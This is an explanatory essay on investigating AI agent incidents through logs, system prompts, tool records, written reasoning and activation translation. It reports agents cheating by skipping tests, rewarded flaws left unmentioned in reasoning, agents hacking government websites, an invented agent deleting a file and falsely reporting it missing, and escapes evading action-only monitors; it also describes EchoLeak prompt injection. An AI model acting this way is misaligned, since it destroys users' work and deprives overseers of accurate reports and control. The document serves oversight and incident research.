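*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) predicted that a record of a robot's internal states would let an investigator discover "exactly why" it had made a wrong decision. That is plausible for a robot that chooses its actions by explicit rules, because a recorder can store which rule applied, but a language model has no such list of rules.

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turns the idea of an ethical black box, a data recorder for robots, into a draft standard. The recorder can store both the position the robot commanded for each motor and the position the motor reached, so an investigator can check whether the command worked. Other fields can hold text the robot received and produced, and a code for each decision, with a reason. Each entry includes the time on both the robot's clock and the recorder's, in case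 they differ. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, and when the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest. However, nearly all the operational fields are optional, including the one for decisions and reasons.

The draft also suggests that a robot could use the recorder to answer a user who asks "Why did you just do that?" This would break the one-way rule, as the draft acknowledges in a footnote. Using the recorder this way would also make the robot's answer useless as corroboration.

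A British research project, RoboTIPS, tested such recorders in staged accidents. In July 2022 five volunteers acted out an accident with a Pepper care robot. Two investigators inspected the scene, questioned the witnesses and read the robot's logs. According to RoboTIPS, the investigators correctly deduced the robot's part in the accident.

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a later exercise with a more mixed result. It staged a mock accident with a real powered exoskeleton, a wearable frame that helps its user lift things. "Paul", the wearer, scuffled with his co-worker "Mike", who fell and accused Paul of using the machine's added strength to push him. Paul denied it, then went on lifting boxes alone until one fell on his face. He said the exoskeleton had stopped responding, while a manager thought he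 had been too upset to control it.

The two investigators did not know the script. They found that all the recorded values had dropped to zero when Paul fell, and concluded with high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost power. They were right, as the organisers had planned the power cut. The data therefore supported Paul's account over the manager's.

The evidence could not establish what happened in the scuffle. The recorder showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms at the time, which supports Paul's account, but a fault that day had stopped it from recording data from the muscle sensors. Even with that data, the evidence might have been weak. The recorder took readings once a second, and its position sensors were at the elbows, so it could have missed a quick shove from the shoulder.

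### A scheme for AI agents

Ezell and colleagues set out what investigators would need to explain an incident involving a language-model agent. They divide it into three groups:

- Activity logs contain every input and output, both for the model and for each part of the harness, such as a filter that screens the model's answers.
- System documentation and access cover the exact version, the settings, a log of changes and, in severe cases, access to the model itself.
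- Tool information covers which tools the agent had, what they allowed it to do, and their state before, during and after the agent used them, such as the contents of a shopping cart.

They also distinguish between what every incident report should include and what developers should keep and hand over on request. A report would include the version, the temperature and seed, a basic description of the tools and a redacted log. Developers would share complete logs only if an investigator needed them, because the logs may contain users' private information.

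Their example of EchoLeak shows how little an outsider can explain without such records. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker send an email with hidden instructions and cause Copilot to reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Public notices described the attack but not whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden commands for its user's requests or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, an investigator would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and any written reasoning.

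The table shows whether each of nine traces can check five kinds of claim an agent might make. "Yes" means a sound record can usually settle the claim by itself, and "partly" means it helps but needs supporting evidence. The table omits written reasoning because the model writes that as well as the account being checked.

| Trace | What it was told | What it saw | What it did | What it caused | Why |
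|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact input to the model | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| System prompt and its change history | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
| Memory and retrieved documents | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Model version | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Sampling settings | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Tool calls | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Tool outputs | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
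| Harness logs | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Outside records | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |

### What the model received

If an agent says that nobody told it about a spending limit, the best evidence is the exact input the model received just before it spent the money. A list of the messages in the conversation is not enough, because the harness may have cut or summarised them by then. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) presents TRACE, a research tool that logs the complete text assembled before each call to the model and the request as the harness sent it to the provider. An investigator can compare the two to see whether anything changed between assembly and sending. Neither record includes anything the provider may add after the request arrives.

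The exact input can refute a claim that the model never had certain information, but it is much weaker evidence that the model used that information. For example, a spending limit in the middle of a very long input may not have affected the model's next action.

Some of the input may come from earlier sessions. Hagar used TRACE to test how much a single remembered sentence can affect which sources a model cites. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered questions about the 2026 American midterm elections, all using the same ten search results for each question. When the memory was that the user liked to read a certain publisher, that publisher was 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to be among the first three sources cited. A memory about the user's houseplant had no detectable effect.

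Another memory was that the user distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about the election's integrity. With this memory, Claude Opus 5.5 cited an article containing misinformation or a conspiracy theory in 54% of answers, up from 24%. OpenAI's three models never cited those articles.

The harness inserted each memory as a message hidden from the user's screen. A log of the visible conversation would therefore contain the same question with different answers and nothing to explain the difference. An investigator needs the text of the memory and a record of when the harness inserted it.

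Even then, the log cannot show that the memory caused a particular citation. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Luna cited the preferred right-leaning publisher among its first three sources in 8% of answers without the memory and 58% with it. If the memory never discouraged a citation, it caused about six in seven of the citations in the second group, but the log of a single answer does not show whether its citation was one of them.

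A web address in a log is poor evidence of what an agent read, because the page may have changed since. The harness would have to save the text of each document when the agent retrieves it.

### The system prompt and the Grok incidents

The system prompt is good evidence of what the operator wanted the model to do, and its change history can help explain sudden shifts in the system's behaviour. Two 2025 incidents involving xAI's chatbot Grok show how useful these records can be, and how a prompt that looks complete can mislead.

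When Grok brought up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations that May, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, the company said the change was made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Anyone with copies of Grok's replies can test this explanation. If Grok had been giving the same strange answers on 13 May, the change could not have started them.

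Grok had also told users that its instructions required it to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real. This broadly matches xAI's statement, but the company did not disclose exactly how the prompt had changed, so outsiders could not check the details. A model can often repeat its system prompt because the prompt is in its input, but it can also invent one.

According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, whoever made the modification got around xAI's review process. xAI promised stricter checks and began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website that keeps a dated history of changes to files.

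On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the previous weekend xAI had added a line to the published prompt telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Outsiders could therefore see the line, which was an obvious possible cause of the posts.

Four days later xAI instead blamed an update to other code. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes its explanation that the update, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. These were live for 16 hours and, Dataconomy reports, included "tell it like it is" and "reflect the tone and context of the post". If xAI was right, the file on GitHub could not be relied on to show everything Grok received. Only the input as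 sent to the model would have contained both the published prompt and whatever the other code had added.

xAI also said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", according to iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). Yet Maginative quotes a post by Elon Musk, xAI's owner, from the same day. He wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".

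Both explanations could be partly right, since an instruction may bring out behaviour that training has made possible. If the offensive replies began only after 11 p.m. on 7 July, the code update is a better explanation than the weekend's prompt change alone. But the weekend's line was presumably still in the prompt, so the two may have worked together. The best test would be to give the same model the same posts with each instruction removed in turn, then repeat this with a different model. Outsiders would need the full inputs and access to the model to do this.

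A third Grok problem that month came from a tool output. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that Grok 4, when asked for its surname, searched the internet because it didn't have one, and picked up a viral meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler". An investigator who studied only the prompts would have missed the search results that led to that answer. xAI also found that when users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it searched for what xAI or Musk had said. Tool calls like these can be evidence of why a system answered as it did. If Grok said it had formed a view without considering Musk's, a logged search for Musk's opinion just before the answer would count heavily against that claim.

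### The model version and its settings

The same model name may refer to different models over time, so Hagar's tool records both the name the harness requested and the name the provider reported. A mismatch is good evidence that a different model answered, but a match is less informative because it relies on the provider's own label.

A log of changes between versions can narrow down the cause of new behaviour without identifying it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, which then became excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues recount that OpenAI had made several changes that each looked beneficial on its own. The company thought the combination might have caused the problem, but wasn't sure even with all its own records.

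Sampling settings are mainly useful for replay. They can also refute a narrow claim by the operator, such as that the system always ran at a temperature of zero, but they contain no information about what an agent saw or did.

### Tool calls, tool outputs and harness logs

A tool call is an exact record of what the model requested, but the harness may have blocked the request, changed it or sent it more than once. Suppose an agent pays a supplier and the bank takes a minute to reply. The harness treats the payment as failed and automatically sends it again. The agent says it paid once, and the transcript contains one tool call, but the bank has two payments. To see how both records can be correct, an investigator needs a harness log that includes the retry.

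Tool outputs show what the tool reported, which is not always what happened. They can also contain information that nobody meant the agent to have. Dubois and colleagues describe a safety test called AgentHarm, in which error messages exposed a file path containing the word "benchmark". This revealed to the model that it was in a test, and researchers discovered the problem only later. If a model in that test had said it saw no sign that the situation was artificial, investigators could have checked its statement against those error messages.

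Some relevant facts predate the run. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an agent whose log consists of screenshots of its browser. The screenshots may not show whether the agent or its user accepted a website's data policy in an earlier session, so an investigator would need the state of the browser when the run began.

### An invented example

Suppose a company asks an agent to delete an old copy of its third-quarter budget and summarise the current one. The agent reports that it could not write the summary because the current budget, q3_budget.csv, "was already missing". The files are on a server run by another firm, which keeps its own log.

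| Clock time | Kept by | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:11 | Harness | Tool call: list the files in /finance |
| 14:02:11 | Harness | Tool output: notes.txt, q3_budget.csv, q3_budget_old.csv |
| 14:02:50 | Harness | Input shortened: file list replaced with "Listed /finance" |
| 14:03:05 | Harness | Tool call: rm /finance/q3_budget*.csv |
| 14:03:05 | Harness | Tool output: empty |
| 14:03:30 | Harness | Tool call: open /finance/q3_budget.csv |
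| 14:03:30 | Harness | Tool output: no such file |
| 14:01:11 | File server | LIST /finance, account agent-7 |
| 14:02:05 | File server | DELETE q3_budget.csv, account agent-7 |
| 14:02:05 | File server | DELETE q3_budget_old.csv, account agent-7 |

The last tool output is consistent with the agent's report but provides almost no support for it, because the file would have been missing at 14:03:30 whether somebody else had deleted it that morning or the agent had deleted it 25 seconds earlier.

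The file list from 14:02:11 is much better evidence, because it could have either supported or contradicted the agent's claim. If q3_budget.csv had not been on the list, that would have strongly supported the claim. The file was on the list, so it was not missing when the agent started.

That entry alone does not establish who deleted the file. The tool call at 14:03:05 suggests an answer, because its command, "rm", deletes files. The asterisk stands for any characters or none, so the command covers the current budget as well as the old copy. The empty output is ambiguous because "rm" normally prints nothing when it succeeds, but the harness might also have lost an error message. The file server's log confirms that an account named agent-7 deleted both files.

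The server logged the agent's request for the folder list at 14:01:11, exactly a minute before the harness recorded the same request, so the server's clock is a minute slow. The server's log puts the deletion at 14:02:05, which seems to support the agent's account because the harness recorded the agent listing the folder six seconds later. With the clock corrected, the deletion took place at 14:03:05, the moment of the agent's command.

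The conclusion would have been different if the server's log had shown an employee's account deleting q3_budget.csv just before 14:03:05. The agent would still have been wrong to say that the file was already missing when it began, but it would not have destroyed the file. If employees could also log in as agent-7, the server's log would be weaker evidence against the agent, although the matching times would still be considerable evidence.

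The records don't show why the agent gave a false report. By the time it wrote the report, the harness had removed the list of files from its input. The model could have worked out what had happened from the delete command, which was still in its input, but nothing there directly showed that the current budget had been among the files. An investigator could put the list back and run the final step many times. If the false claim became much rarer, the shortened input would be a likely cause.

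### How far outsiders get with public traces

People outside an AI company often have only the records held outside it. In September 2026 investigators at Transluce tried to work out from public records what a large number of AI agents had been doing on the internet. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) examines a security service that scans web addresses and keeps public reports of the scans. Agents had apparently used the service to get around restrictions on their internet access, leaving tens of thousands of queries behind.

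In three cases, agents that had failed to find ordinary statistics or documents tried to hack the websites that held them. The investigators used shared targets, tactics and timing to tie two of these cases to a group of agents that OpenAI had confirmed as its own. They found no sign that any attempt succeeded but could not rule it out, because the agents might have used private scans or other routes.

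That caution was justified, because on the day they published, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI's agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. A week later, another group of outsiders, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026), published *Rogue Agents Investigation* after 48 hours with public data. They found that agents had entered staging environments, which are copies of websites that developers use for testing. Some of the agents' methods had erased records or made them inaccessible, so the group could not rule out access to sensitive data either.

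Outside records can sometimes reveal an agent's task. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website, made on 17 June through a Portuguese web archive. The requests contained codes for the 2017–2018 school year, victims of race-related bullying and four states. A question in DeepSearchQA, Google's public test of web research, asks about the same year, kind of bullying and states. Few other tasks would need the same combination, so the match is strong evidence of what the agents were looking for.

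The operator was harder to identify. More than 10,000 requests included a tag beginning with "oai", and 99.6% of those used the code numbers from the test question. The tag points towards OpenAI, but whoever sends a request can set the tag to anything.

The investigators were also unsure about the purpose of some individual requests. One contained the text "1 OR 1=1" where the website expected a state's number. This is a basic hacking technique that can make a badly protected database ignore its filters. In the 40 seconds before that request, the agents had tried 0, −1, 99 and 999 as state numbers. They may have been looking for a weakness, or only trying to learn which numbers the site accepted. Cable and colleagues wrote that the purpose was unclear without the agents' reasoning and more context.

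In a similar set of 899 requests to Canada's national archives, 13 contained attack code. The tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but the investigators did not confidently attribute the requests to the company. Two of the October 2026 reports in Transluce's *Incident Investigations* describe both the model and the operator as unknown.

An outside record can also show when an event happened without showing why. Some of the agents used an abandoned German wiki as a message board, and its history contains about 13,000 of their edits from one week in June. The edits stopped on 22 June, which Willison says was "presumably because OpenAI shut them down". The wiki's history is good evidence for the date, but confirming the reason would require OpenAI's records.

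### What current logs leave out

Better access to internal logs would not fill every gap, because many logging systems do not record the information an investigator would want. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies of how researchers record and analyse what agents do. Logging systems generally store inputs, outputs, timings and individual calls to models and tools, but they record other information less consistently.

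Exchanges between agents are one trace that can confirm or refute an AI system's account. If a planning agent asks another agent to cancel an order, each may have a detailed log of its own steps without either log linking the cancellation to the request. An investigator could then establish that the second agent cancelled the order, but not who told it to.

Permissions are also often missing from logs. An agent may say it was allowed to use a customer's stored card, but the log may contain only the payment and not the rules in force at that moment. An investigator needs those rules to judge the claim, as investigators did at Chernobyl.

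The third is reasoning, which a logging system can store only if the agent writes it out.

Wang and colleagues also found that most systems record from inside the agent's own software. A smaller group observes the agent from outside, for example by watching network traffic and the operating system. Records from inside usually make it clearer which step of the task an action belonged to, while outside observation can catch actions that the agent's software did not log. They name only two systems that combine both. The survey covers published research, so commercial products may differ.

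Watson, a system described in the survey, tries to fill the gaps afterwards by reconstructing reasoning that could have led from an agent's inputs to its outputs. The reconstruction may suggest what to test, but it is an inference by another program. An investigator who filed it with the logs could end up using a guess about the agent's reasons to corroborate the agent's own explanation.

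## Is a model's written reasoning a recording or another account?

Reasoning that another program reconstructs afterwards is guesswork, but many models write their own reasoning before they act. The hotel agent wrote that Friday's price needed checking, then contacted the booking site. That sentence was in the transcript before any customer complained, much as a cockpit voice recorder captures a pilot's remark before anyone knows there will be an investigation. But it is also a statement by the system under investigation about what it was going to do and why.

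A model's written reasoning is good evidence of which words the model produced and when. How reliably it gives the real reason for an action depends on how often models act on something they leave out of it.

### Comparison with a cockpit voice recording

A pilot's remarks in flight and a model's reasoning before a tool call have an advantage over a witness interview because they come before the outcome is known. An agent's stated reasons for deleting a file are less likely to be excuses if it wrote them before the deletion than if it wrote them afterward to an angry customer.

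Both kinds of record have gaps. Pilots talk mostly to coordinate with each other and do much of their thinking silently. A model does a lot of calculation before each word, but only the word goes into the transcript.

A cockpit microphone picks up sounds that the pilots didn't mean as statements, such as warning horns, clicks and tones of voice, and investigators can check what the pilots said against them. A model's written reasoning contains only what the model wrote, so an investigator who doubts it has to check it against something else, such as the tool calls.

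A model uses its written reasoning, because each sentence becomes part of its input. If the model works out a price in its reasoning, it may take the figure from there when it makes the booking, whereas a pilot's remark may have no effect on what he does. Investigators can also change a sentence of the reasoning and resample what follows to see whether the action changes.

### What written reasoning has revealed

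Written reasoning can show whether an agent did something deliberately or by mistake. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation in which one of OpenAI's agents planned in its reasoning to cheat by skipping unit tests, which are small checks of whether code works. A log of its actions would have shown that the tests did not run, but a fault could have caused that. Investigators of a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, also quoted agents' reasoning.

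Asking a model afterwards what it did may be much less useful. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked.

As AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains, a system is monitorable to the extent that people can tell from the available evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read a model's reasoning outperformed those that saw only its actions, and that longer reasoning usually revealed more. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes this advantage as potentially large, but raises the concern that it may not survive changes in how developers train models.

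There is also reason to expect a model to write out some of its work on hard tasks. A model of the usual design passes its input through a fixed number of layers of calculation to produce each word. If a problem needs more steps than the layers allow, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so the written reasoning is part of the work rather than a commentary on it. But a model could write out every step of a programming task without mentioning why it skipped the tests.

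*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, recommended that developers invest in reading models' reasoning alongside other safety methods. It accepted that this monitoring would miss some misbehaviour and warned that it might be fragile. Training is one threat to it. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment in which penalising models for reasoning about cheating led them to hide what they were doing. An investigator therefore needs to know whether the developer trained the model on the content of its reasoning, because such training makes an innocent-looking passage weaker evidence.

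### Experiments with planted hints

To find out whether a model leaves out something that influenced it, researchers need to know what the influence was. The simplest way to know is to plant the influence themselves.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with inputs that favoured one answer. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example was "(A)". In another, the user suggested an answer. The biased inputs lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, but the models' explanations gave other reasons for the wrong answers. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

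Those models wrote reasoning only because the researchers asked them to. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested two models trained to reason at length. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. If a model chose the hinted answer only when given the hint, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged using it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

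At these rates, an investigator can conclude little when a model's reasoning doesn't acknowledge a hint. Suppose she thinks Claude 3.7 Sonnet is equally likely to have used a hint or ignored it, and its reasoning doesn't acknowledge the hint. The model fails to acknowledge about 75% of the hints it uses and, we assume, nearly all of those it ignores. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.75, and the probability that it used the hint falls only from 50% to 43%. For DeepSeek R1, it falls to 38%. A statement that the model relied on the hint would be much stronger evidence, because a model that ignored the hint would rarely write one.

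The same researchers trained a model in six environments where a planted flaw let it earn full reward for wrong answers. It learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six environments its reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

The experiments are a severe test because a model can copy a hinted answer without working anything out. A model that needed several steps to use a hint would have been more likely to mention it. But many decisions that investigators care about are equally simple, such as an agent choosing the answer its user seems to want.

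### Newer models can do more without writing it down

The difficulty of the problems that models can solve without writing out their reasoning has risen quickly. AISI gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best of the models AISI had tested before could solve problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

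The times are estimates of difficulty, and mathematics problems are not much like an agent's usual work. But a person can decide to move a hotel booking or delete a file in seconds. If a model can do 40 minutes' worth of mathematics without writing out its reasoning, an investigator cannot assume that it had to write down its reasons for such a decision.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how well they can control what their reasoning contains. A model that can solve problems without written reasoning could leave more out of the text, and a model that can control its reasoning could shape what the text includes. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability.

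They found that models reason better without writing when the base model, the version before later training, has a lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a passage of N words it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | the words before it))

where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among eight equally likely words. Developers try to lower this number because doing so improves models in general. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, also finds a strong correlation and wants all leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models. If it holds, written reasoning will become a less complete record as a side effect of ordinary progress, without anyone intending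 it.

Some design changes have the same effect. draganover cites a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a model that passes its input through the same layers several times. Looping allows more steps of calculation before each word, so the model relies less on the text to work out intermediate steps.

Evidence that models have little control over their written reasoning has also weakened. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that several leading models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning, and became worse with further training and longer reasoning. That supported treating the text as a record, since a model that cannot shape its reasoning on request probably cannot disguise it either. But OpenAI's November study found that control can increase with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, and with training on text from other models. AISI likewise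 found recent models better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

AISI gave these models explicit instructions and, 凤凰网科技 notes, published no figures on how often models leave things out in ordinary use. A model's ability to omit something is not evidence that it did so in a particular case. The evidence for GPT-6 Astra is more direct. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's documentation as reporting that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did about theirs.

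AISI had expected some of this. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues used 25 expert interviews to assess how the means of auditing, monitoring and investigating AI systems might weaken. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concluded in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that oversight depends on were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that one purpose of oversight is to understand, after an incident, what happened.

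Investigators cannot rely on actions alone. In the weakest of AISI's simulated secure environments, 45% of the escapes that Claude Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Written reasoning may therefore still add a lot, even though it has become a less complete record. How much an investigator can infer from an omission in that reasoning depends on the model. They would want to know how often that version, on tasks of similar difficulty, leaves out influences that researchers planted.

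### Raw reasoning and summaries

Even complete reasoning can be hard to interpret. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, has had rare access to the raw reasoning of OpenAI's models. During training, words such as "craft", "vantage", "illusions" and "marinade" became far more common in that reasoning than in normal English, according to *人类，越来越难理解AI* (Techno 之王, 2026), an article about a podcast interview with Schoen. He estimates that these words have roughly their usual meaning a third of the time and are too vague to interpret the rest of the time. He thinks this happens because nothing forces the reasoning to follow standard English.

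If a user asks such a model why it keeps writing "illusions", it replies that it never used the word, but the raw text shows that it did. Some products remove earlier reasoning from the model's input, which could explain the denial.

Most outsiders never see a model's raw reasoning. Many providers instead return a summary, which another model may write. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it gave competitive advantage as one reason for withholding the reasoning, since rivals could use it to train their own models. It also wanted to be able to monitor reasoning that it had not trained to be suitable for users.

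Suppose the agent that deleted the current budget along with the old copy had written this before its command: "The asterisk will match the current file too, but it saves typing both names." The summary might be "Working out a command to remove the old budget file". That is accurate but omits the only evidence that the agent had noticed what the command would do. Someone would probably call the deletion an accident after reading the summary, but not after reading the raw text.

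A summary can also make unclear reasoning seem clear. If the raw text contains "disclaimer illusions" in the middle of a calculation, a summariser has to omit the phrase or assign it a meaning, and the reader will not know that this happened. A reasoning summary is closer to India's preliminary report on the Air India crash, which paraphrased the pilots' exchange about the fuel switches without identifying who said what, than to an NTSB transcript.

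A summary is therefore useful to an outside investigator mainly for what it contains. If it mentions a plan to skip the tests, the raw reasoning probably does too, although the summariser could have misinterpreted it. A summary without such a plan is very weak evidence that the model had none, because both the model and the summariser could have left it out. Some providers report how many tokens of reasoning the model produced, so an investigator can at least see how much is missing when, for example, 8,000 tokens are reduced to a 100-token summary.

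### Translating internal activity into text

While a model processes text, it works with long lists of numbers called activations, which determine what it writes next. Activations can include information that never appears in the model's written reasoning. If investigators could read them reliably, they could recover some of that information, which is comparable to the unspoken thoughts of pilots that a cockpit microphone misses.

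Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that Anthropic uses to translate activations into English. It needs two additional copies of the model. The first, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a short text z. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the text and tries to reproduce the original numbers. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average squared error:

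L = E‖h − R(z)‖²

Here R(z) is the reconstruction and E means the average over many activations. The researchers score the reconstructions by the share of the variation in the activations that they capture. Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the texts carry a good deal of information about the activations. But the formula rewards accurate reconstruction whether or not the sentences in the texts are true.

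In one case, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflicting result. The transcript shows the discrepancy but not the reason for it. The translations suggested that the model had calculated 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own figure. Deception appeared in the translations only where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive anyone.

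They checked the first part of this explanation with attribution graphs, which estimate how much different internal features contribute to an output. The graphs also showed an early calculation, which influenced the answer more than the tool's result did. This corroborates the explanation of where 491 came from, because the graphs could have shown that the tool's result had more influence. It gives weaker support to the conclusion about deception.

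Researchers can also test a translation by changing it. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number when asked for one. When the system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward, it almost always gave an even number instead and never mentioned the reward, although the translations did. The researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the translations, converted both versions back into numbers and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change of the same kind, so the translation had probably identified something that affected the choice.

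Individual statements in the translations are less reliable. They sometimes include details plainly absent from the input, such as the line "Wearing my white jacket" when the input was a couplet about a rabbit. Statements are right more often when they describe general themes or recur at several points in the text. Investigators can check claims about the input against the transcript, but not claims about what the model believed.

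This matters for one of the method's main uses, detecting when a model treats a situation as a test but doesn't write that it does. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this in 16% of runs of a test of destructive actions during programming, on 26% of problems in a common programming benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations with users. The rate was higher in tests than in ordinary use, as expected if the method works, and it fell when researchers made the tests more realistic. These results support the measure overall, but its result for any one run is much less certain. The method flagged two of 50 real programming sessions, and both turned out to be conversations about designing tests.

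In another experiment, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motive and asked an automated investigator to find it. The investigator succeeded less than 3% of the time without translations and still only 12% to 15% of the time with them.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic is putting more effort into such tools. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigations of these incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" at the time. Anthropic now bases some of its working monitors on translated activity, but does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. For now, an investigator can use a translation to decide what to test next, but should not treat it as a record of the model's reasons.

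Applying the method to every word of a long transcript takes too much computation, because the verbaliser writes hundreds of tokens for each activation. But anyone with the model and the exact text it processed can recompute the activations afterwards, apart from small differences in arithmetic, and translate only the passages that matter, so nobody has to save the activations during the run. Only the developer can do this for most commercial models, but outsiders can do it for open models, and Anthropic has released trained translators for several of those.

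## Can an AI run be replayed, and what does a replay prove?

An investigator can use the saved text to rerun the model and see what it does, as well as to recompute its activations. People investigated machines by rerunning them long before language models existed, and two older cases show how much the result depends on what goes into the rerun.

### Two replays of physical accidents

Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, count six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave patients massive overdoses. According to Hackaday's *Killed by a Machine* (2015), the manufacturer, AECL, repeatedly tested the machine after an early accident but could not reproduce the fault. The only cause it could think of was a faulty microswitch, so it redesigned the microswitch circuit. The later accidents happened with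 the new circuit in place.

Two of the accidents happened in the spring of 1986 at a hospital in Tyler, Texas. Both times the machine displayed "Malfunction 54", a message the manuals did not mention, and AECL's engineers could not reproduce it either. After the second accident, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, repeated the treatment steps with the operator, who remembered what she had typed. She had entered the code for X-rays by mistake, moved the cursor back up and changed it to the code for electrons. They repeated this until the message appeared.

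The fault depended on typing speed, because the machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets and missed a correction that the operator typed within that time. Hager wrote out the steps, which survive as Computing Cases' *How to Produce a Malfunction 54*, and AECL reproduced the fault once he had explained how fast to type. A log of the keys without their timing would not have been enough, but the operator supplied the timing from memory. The replay then corroborated her account, since the machine could have behaved normally.

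A rerun can also be too easy, as in the investigation of US Airways flight 1549. In January 2009 birds disabled both engines of an Airbus A320 shortly after it left LaGuardia Airport in New York, and the captain landed it on the Hudson River. The NTSB later had pilots try to reach a runway in a simulator. Some succeeded, but they knew what was coming and turned towards an airport immediately. When investigators added a 35-second delay for the crew to assess the situation and decide what to do, the aircraft did not reach the runway. The successful runs showed that the aircraft could reach a runway if it turned immediately, but they were poor evidence that the real crew had chosen badly.

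### Four ways to replay an AI run

Investigators can replay an AI run in at least four ways, and each needs different records.

| Kind of replay | What the investigator does | What somebody must have saved |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rerun | Generates the text again and compares it word for word | Exact inputs, model version, sampling settings, seed, tool outputs, and details of the software and hardware |
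| Check of the recorded words | Feeds the recorded text through the model and compares each word with the model's probabilities | Exact inputs and outputs, model version, sampling settings and preferably the seed |
| Resampling | Restarts many times from one recorded point, with new random numbers | Exact input at that point, model version and sampling settings |
| Rerun with live tools | Starts the agent again and lets it use real websites and programs | Starting instructions, model version, harness, and the state of the outside systems |

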